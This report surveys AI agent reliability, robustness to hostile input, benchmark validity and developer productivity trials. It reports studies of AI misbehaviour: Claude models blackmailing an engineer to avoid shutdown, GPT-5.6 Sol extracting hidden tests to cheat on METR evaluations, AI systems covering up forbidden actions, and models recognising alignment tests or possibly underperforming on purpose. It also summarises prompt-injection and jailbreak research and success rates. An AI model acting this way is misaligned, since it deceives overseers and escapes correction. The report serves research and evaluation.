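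- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, such as by issuing a wrong refund, and how much harm this does.

The study tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each agent attempted 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, repeating every task five times.

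Over those two years accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, by the software company causaLens, gives figures for GAIA from the February preprint, which covered 14 models. Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points a year and reliability by about 3, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers later corrected the preprint's calculation of outcome consistency, so the sevenfold difference is only approximate.

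Newer models are much better in some respects. They break fewer rules, and their confidence is better *calibrated*, meaning that when they say they are 80% sure, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA they have not become clearly better at telling which tasks they got wrong. A model that gives 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

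Larger models were usually better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, though their lead in reliability was smaller than their lead in accuracy.

The overall score probably makes progress look slower than it is for a typical user. Rabanser's team calculates outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. An agent that goes from never solving a hard problem to solving it half the time therefore loses consistency, even though it has become more useful. Outcome consistency also makes up only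 a ninth of the overall score. How the agent reaches its answer and how much its costs vary each count for as much. Several robustness scores were already close to their maximum, so they had little room to rise.

None of this helps an agent that has to work unsupervised. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that risky autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. They expect each additional nine (going from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) to be about as hard as the last, and doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. Each nine is also equally hard under the half-life model, but an agent gains one about every year if its horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The disagreement is mainly about whether the fast growth in horizons measured at 50% success also holds at 99.9%,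 where nobody has good data.

### Do errors become more random?

To fix a model's failures, it helps to know whether it makes the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into *bias*, the consistent part, and *variance*, the part that changes between attempts. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has mostly variance. The paper calls variance's share of the total error *incoherence*.

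Researchers generally took at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. On science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, errors were more random when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This isn't only because harder questions need more reasoning, since the pattern also appeared between long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more random.

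As Qwen3 models got larger, the random share of their error fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or grew, although that trend was noisy. Total error fell in both cases. The random share can grow even when random error falls. For example, if a larger model cuts bias from 20 points to 8 and variance, the random part, from 20 to 12, the random share rises from 50% to 60%.

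These results are compatible with the strong agreement between repeated runs in METR's data, because models can fail consistently on most of the tasks they fail and still become more erratic as their attempts get longer. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That inference goes well beyond their data, because most of their tests had clear correct answers. They also warn that bias could dominate if training rewards the wrong thing.

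Random errors are easier to fix than consistent ones. Averaging o4-mini's answers over several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, up to the 32 tested, but left bias unchanged. Averaging works well for exam questions but is much harder with an agent that sends payments or deletes files, because it can't take those actions 32 times and average the results.

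## Does scale help with unfamiliar, altered or hostile input?

Larger models usually handle unfamiliar problems and reworded questions better than smaller ones, but size alone gives little protection against people who try to mislead them. Training against attacks provides most of that protection, and longer reasoning adds to it when the rules are clear. A model that behaves well in the situations its developer trained it on may behave badly in others, and the kind of training material seems to affect its behaviour more than the amount does.

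### Learning the wrong rule

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those that occur in use. For a spam filter, one occurs when spammers change their vocabulary, and whether the filter still works depends on the rule it learned.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of neural networks to *shortcuts*, rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Suppose a model has learned to add whenever a school maths problem contains the word "more", because that worked in nearly all the problems it has seen. If Anna has 12 stamps and Ben has 5 more, adding correctly gives 17 for Ben. But if Anna has 12 stamps, 5 more than Ben, adding still gives 17, when Ben has 7. A benchmark made of typical problems can't distinguish this model from one that works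 out who has more.

A larger and more varied training set contains more of the exceptions that make a shortcut fail. It also makes fewer situations unfamiliar, which improves results without making the model any better at handling real novelty. Outsiders can't easily separate the two effects because companies don't publish their training data. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on the games of ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI could have trained it on similar games. The AI-written proofs of open problems are better evidence because there was no known solution to copy. They show that the best models can deal with new problems, at least in mathematics.

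### Changed numbers and irrelevant sentences

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an early study by researchers at Apple, changed the names and numbers in school maths problems from a popular benchmark, and most models scored lower on the new versions. Adding sentences that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. For example, a problem might ask how many pens a shop sold if it sold 40 on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's pens were slightly scratched. The answer is still 70, but a misled model subtracts five.

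The result from adding irrelevant sentences is more convincing than the one from changing the numbers. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a somewhat lower score doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original problems.

Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and published eleven in 2023. One was Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 later reversed the trend. Another required the model to redefine a well-known constant, for example to treat π as 462, and then give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer from the value they had memorised.

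Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models with more training to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but also more wrong ones where earlier models would have declined to answer. The larger models still made mistakes on easy questions, so users could not find a level of difficulty at which they could safely trust the answers.

Some of these weaknesses have since shrunk. A model that can prove new theorems is very unlikely to fail a school problem because someone changed the numbers. It is less clear how much rewording still matters, though larger models were usually more robust in agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, which included reworded instructions. The problem that Zhou's group described is only partly solved, since newer models in the agent tests were better calibrated but not always better at recognising their own wrong answers.

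### Why attackers are different

An attacker searches for the difficult inputs that ordinary users encounter only by chance. If a spam filter misjudges a random 1% of emails and a spammer tries 200 independent wordings of a message, there is an 87% chance that at least one gets through.

Developers normally train a model to make its average loss small. *Adversarial training* aims at the worst case instead, by minimising

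average over inputs x of [ the largest loss on t(x), for any t in T ]

where T is the set of changes an attacker can make to an input without changing its right answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that nobody can list T in advance. Developers train against the attacks they know about, and attackers find others.

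### Does size make a model harder to fool?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested models from two open families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most tasks required the model to choose between two answers, such as whether or not an email was spam. An attack counted as successful only if it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

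Larger models that had not been trained against attacks were only sometimes harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training worked much more reliably. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute in total, because each round used more.

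Larger models also kept more of this defence against a slightly different attack. When the hostile text came a little before the end of the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones stopped improving. When the text came at the very beginning, no model was reliably protected.

The attacker can also use more compute. For any one model, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed to keep the same success rate. For example, if the attacker's required compute grows as the square root of the defender's, multiplying the defender's compute by 100 multiplies the attacker's by only 10. The balance shifted towards the defender as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually have the advantage. But that projection comes from Pythia models on the spam task, and even the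 largest took only about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

Results from much larger models give little reason to expect that size alone makes a model robust. Zaremba and colleagues write that scaling up pretraining has improved robustness little, if at all. They cite a comparison by Ren and colleagues in which models with more pretraining compute did worse on tests of *jailbreaks*, inputs designed to get a model to break its safety rules.

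### What longer reasoning adds

Inference compute has helped more. Zaremba and colleagues attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how long the models reasoned. In one group of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions.

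On tasks with a clear right answer, the attacker's success rate generally fell as the models reasoned longer, often towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks or told them what to expect. In a few cases, the success rate rose at first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

Longer reasoning often failed to help when the rules were vague. For example, it can be unclear whether an answer to a question about plagiarism gives general information or practical help, and even human judges often disagreed about such cases. Attackers could find wording that was not clearly forbidden. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model applying its safety rules to a judge applying the law, who may decide better with more time but needs someone else to fix the law. They also found attacks aimed at the reasoning itself, which can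 reduce the benefit of thinking longer.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that the closer the components of an attacked input are to a model's training data, the more robustness the model gains from extra reasoning at inference. In its experiments, reasoning greatly improved the robustness of models that were already fairly robust. The hypothesis implies that even light additional training on attacked examples would make later reasoning more effective. If the hypothesis is right, a company can't simply make up for missing training by letting the model think longer.

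### Hidden instructions in 2026

The most pressing attack on agents is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. These instructions resemble the irrelevant sentence in a maths problem, except that the attacker chose them to do damage.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model was vulnerable. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Capability and robustness were only weakly related. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was both highly capable and the easiest model to attack.

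Companies' own tests and those of the security firm Gray Swan give a wide range of results:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | public competition | average per attempt | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | public competition | average per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
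| Claude Opus 4.6 | restricted coding tasks | up to 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own test | average | 3.77% |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's figures for Opus 4.5. They are much higher than the model's competition result, which counts all participants' attempts, including weak ones. If the strong attacks had been independent, a hundred of them would have succeeded at least once about 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that some scenarios resisted even a persistent attacker.

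How often an attack succeeds can depend as much on the setting as on the model. In the two Opus 4.6 results in the table, both reported by VentureBeat, the model resisted every attack in restricted coding tasks but failed in most cases in a graphical interface. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests succeeded about 0.05% of the time when sent directly through chat, and about 75 times as often when hidden in outside content.

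Resistance to prompt injection has improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the two Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%, and new attacks may work where the tested ones did not. The improvement probably came more from training and safeguards than from scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 that is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

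Even a low attack success rate can be serious for an agent that reads untrusted material all day. At Sol's rate of 3.77%, an attacker who showed equally effective instructions to 10,000 agents would succeed against about 377.

Models also differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no general jailbreak for either at an estimated cost below $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. Grok 4.5's predecessor, Grok 4, had one of the largest known training runs, so a developer that can afford a lot of compute doesn't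 necessarily produce a secure model.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Models can also misbehave in unfamiliar situations when no one is attacking them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training was ordinary chat without tools, so working as an agent was unlike most of that training. The researchers think the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

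They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests:

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 22% |
| similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| a larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
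| advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the advice data was much less like the test, because in it a user faces the dilemma and the model advises them, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score in a broader automated audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Such training also makes the test less useful, because a good score is then weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

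The quality of the explanations mattered. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first trained on documents describing different principles.

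Training against tests can transfer well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have made narrow shortcuts less useful. The problems were well understood and had public tests, so the result is less reassuring about problems that nobody has thought to measure.

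Anthropic has not solved the general problem. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The better results from May don't contradict this, because they came from carefully chosen training material and a limited set of tests.

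It is still unclear whether a much larger model, given the same training, would behave well in a wider range of unfamiliar situations. Kutasov's experiments did not vary model size systematically, and Chen's group tested only a 4.7-fold increase. The results from Howe and colleagues suggest that size may help in situations close to the training examples, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it in situations the training did not prepare the model for.

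## Why do test scores overstate performance in real work?

Test scores overstate performance in real work mainly because tests check only part of what a user needs and use tidier tasks than most jobs involve. Software maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests would have accepted only about half. Some models also score higher because they saw the answers in training or exploit the scoring program. Faulty questions usually lower scores instead.

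Most of the measurements come from programming, because researchers can compare an automatic score with the judgment of the people responsible for the code.

### Remembered answers and faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, has 500 problems drawn from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, on the model's change. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the second checks that everything else still works.

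OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. One reason was *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including the line numbers, from the problem's ID alone. OpenAI did not say how many problems each model had memorized, so readers can't calculate exactly how much contamination raised the scores.

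The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was tests that required a detail missing from the problem description. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In other cases, the tests covered three bugs when the description covered only one.

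The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and the test itself probably caused at least some of that slowdown.

Contamination lets a model solve problems despite such faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, about 6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

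These two errors partly cancel in a model's total score, but they make comparisons between models unreliable, because a model that has memorized more answers can score higher than a model that programs better. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix.

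### Passing the tests is only part of the job

A programmer who contributes to a shared project also has to write tests, document the change and follow the project's conventions. To measure how much these requirements matter, METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from a field trial of AI coding tools. The agent passed all of a task's hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to *merge*, or add to the project's code.

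Four of those 15 attempts had passed every hidden test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One had a fault in its main function that the hidden tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each attempt. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's code could still have been useful.

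The tasks were not unusually hard for the agent. Its 50% time horizon was 59 minutes, and under the half-life model, an agent with that horizon should complete about 40% of 1.3-hour tasks, close to the 38% measured by the automatic standard. The agent still failed by the human standard. However, the sample was very small, and both projects were large and mature, with stricter standards than much commercial code has to meet.

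METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale the next year. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without telling them which were which.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so their decisions were somewhat arbitrary. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this correction, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the correction, the gap would have been 35 points, so nearly a third of it came from the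 reviewers.

Some rejected changes were just badly written, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. Acceptance also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. That difference shrinks to 4 points, with a very large margin of error, when only models that were the best at their release are compared, so it's poor evidence that the gap between acceptance and benchmark scores is widening.

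The study probably exaggerates the gap for someone who works alongside a model. Each model had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR thinks better prompts could also solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Scoring by a maintainer's standard

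FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, scores code by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers of well-known open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task. They divided their requirements into *blockers*, which would stop them from merging a change, and less serious points such as readability.

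Several of the checks go beyond ordinary tests. One runs the model's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. Another limits which files the model may change and by how much. A language model reviews style and design.

One task is to add a function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no ordinary test of the program's output would have caught the problem. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line will go there. The maintainer considered this serious enough to block the model's code.

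Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight than the previous version on requirements the user doesn't state. For instance, if a report describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, a thorough programmer fixes both. The tasks are also larger, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
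|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the first and last of these models grew from 10 points to 28. Models with similar scores on one test can evidently differ a lot on a more demanding one. These figures don't separate the effect of unstated requirements from the effect of bigger tasks.

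Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, when Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. That score is an average across its changes, not the share that maintainers would merge. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker and up to 100%, depending on its quality, if it clears them all. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes must therefore have cleared every blocker, and the true share could be much higher.

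Comparing FrontierCode with an older benchmark can exaggerate the gap between working code and good code if the FrontierCode score covers only the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, a gap of 51 points. The lower figure appears to come from FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, because the article's figure for Opus 4.8, 13.4%, matches that model's result on them. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 51.8% on all 150 FrontierCode tasks, so most of its apparent gap came from selecting hard tasks.

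FrontierCode is probably a better guide to usable code than its predecessors, but outsiders cannot verify much of this. Cognition sells a coding agent and keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". The standard may also be stricter than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because the reviewers had found a subtle fault in the merged change. A skilled programmer given the same short prompt and one attempt would probably score well below 100% too.

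### Tests favour tidy tasks

Even if marking were perfect, the choice of tasks would still make scores overstate performance. A benchmark has to run the same way for every model, so its designers prefer tasks that are short, self-contained and fully specified, with an answer that a program can check. Cognition gives an example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the model must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The prompt lists the features the model can leave out, the checks for correct results, and a required speedup of at least 5,000 times. At work, a programmer might be told only that "comparing these networks takes too long", and would have to find out what else depends on the code and how fast it needs to be.

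Reinforcement learning is also easiest to use on tasks where success is clear and quick to confirm. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Developers can therefore improve models fastest on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, even if they never train on the benchmark questions.

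*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, criticizes METR's time horizons because METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. A single extra success on those tasks raises the success rate by 7 percentage points. Most of them were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had openly aimed its Codex coding models at both. The post doesn't accuse AI companies of trying to improve their position on METR's chart, because they have good commercial reasons to train for this work. Progress on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, didn't accelerate when reasoning models arrived, which is consistent with targeted training having helped raise the time horizons.

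METR tried to measure the effect of untidy conditions within its own task set. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it rated the "messiness" of tasks using 16 factors. A task is messier if, for example:

- a mistake can't be undone
- each attempt uses up a limited resource
- it is hard to tell whether something happened because of the agent's own actions
- there is no easy way to measure success.

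Messiness hindered the models more than it hindered people. This finding is better evidence than a comparison between two benchmarks, which would differ in subject, marking and difficulty. But it covers only a limited range of work, because METR needed tasks that a program could score, and that excluded the messiest ones. The models had been improving at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness seemed to delay progress without stopping it.

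Models did much worse on the judgement-based tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. A model's score on checkable tasks is a poor predictor of how it would do on work that requires judgement.

### Exploiting the test, and recognising it

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) saw this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

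The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and 60 count as successes, but 12 of those involved cheating. If the evaluator accepts those 12, the success rate is 60%. Counting them as failures lowers it to 48%, and excluding them gives 55% (48 out of 88). An evaluator who misses some of the cheating gets a score that is too high under any of these rules.

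METR believes the wording of the prompt can affect how often a model cheats, so models may cheat more or less often in ordinary use than in METR's tests. Still, a company that accepts code whenever its own tests pass gives a model the same opportunity to cheat, and may end up with software that passes the tests but doesn't work.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it a chance to misbehave. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, in many cases because the setting looked fake or the task looked like bait.

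This is a bigger problem for claims about conduct than for claims about skill. A model can behave well because it has recognised the test, but knowing that a maths problem is part of a test doesn't help to solve it. A model might even do badly on purpose in a capability test, which would make its score too low. The study shows that models can distinguish two kinds of test, but not that they can reliably distinguish a test from real use. Still, a test setting can look fake in ways that real work wouldn't, which gives the model a clue that it is being tested.

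### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical coding model passes the automatic tests on 400 of a benchmark's 500 problems, so its headline score is 80%. The table applies each correction in turn.

| Correction | Assumption | Successes left |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | none | 400 (80%) |
| Remembered answers | 30 passes came from memory | 370 (74%) |
| Faulty tests | 20 correct fixes wrongly failed | 390 (78%) |
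| Cheating | 10 passes exploited the scoring | 380 (76%) |
| Maintainer's review | half of the rest are good enough to merge | 190 (38%) |
| Messier tasks | a quarter of those would fail | about 143 (29%) |

The figure of 30 remembered answers is close to the 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved, and the figure of one half comes from METR's 2026 study. The other numbers are guesses. The first three corrections mostly cancel each other out, and the maintainer's review has by far the largest effect.

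These results don't justify dividing every benchmark score by three. The maintainers judged models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may lose far fewer points in review. Some corrections also overlap, because a careful reviewer would reject most of the cheating anyway. If the model could revise the 190 rejected changes after feedback and repaired half of them, 285 would be good enough to merge, and the final figure would rise from 29% to 43%.

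## What has been measured when models do real work?

In field studies, models have usually been less useful than their test scores suggested, but results have improved quickly wherever researchers have repeated the measurements. AI tools slowed experienced programmers in early 2025 but had probably begun to speed them up by the end of that year. The share of freelance projects an AI agent could complete to a client's standard rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Results have been especially poor when people without expertise had to describe a problem to a model and judge its answer, though the main study of this used models from 2024.

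### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

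The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted for how hard each task was. The result was +19%, so the developers took longer when they could use AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and after the study they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, that is the difference between the 48 minutes they thought they needed and the 71 minutes they actually needed. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large savings, of 39% and 38%.

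Earlier experiments had found that AI helped. In one, developers with AI wrote a simple web server 56% faster, but the task was small and self-contained, and they could see the automatic tests their program had to pass. Studies of everyday work had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before random assignment and included the time developers spent responding to reviewers. Their trial therefore counted time spent checking and repairing AI-written code, which a benchmark of the model alone leaves out.

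The researchers looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI's output was also unreliable (the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and the developers were too optimistic about how much it would help. Not all of these conditions would apply to a beginner or to someone starting a new project.

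METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Trial began | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original developers | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but the bigger problem is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing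 to work without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, for an overall saving of 24%. If the developer keeps the two tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Many developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so the time they recorded for each task was hard to interpret. METR concluded that the real speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest, but that the trial gave only very weak evidence of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found time savings of 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. Its author chose some assumptions that favour large speed-ups to see how much the missing data could matter.

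### Freelance projects

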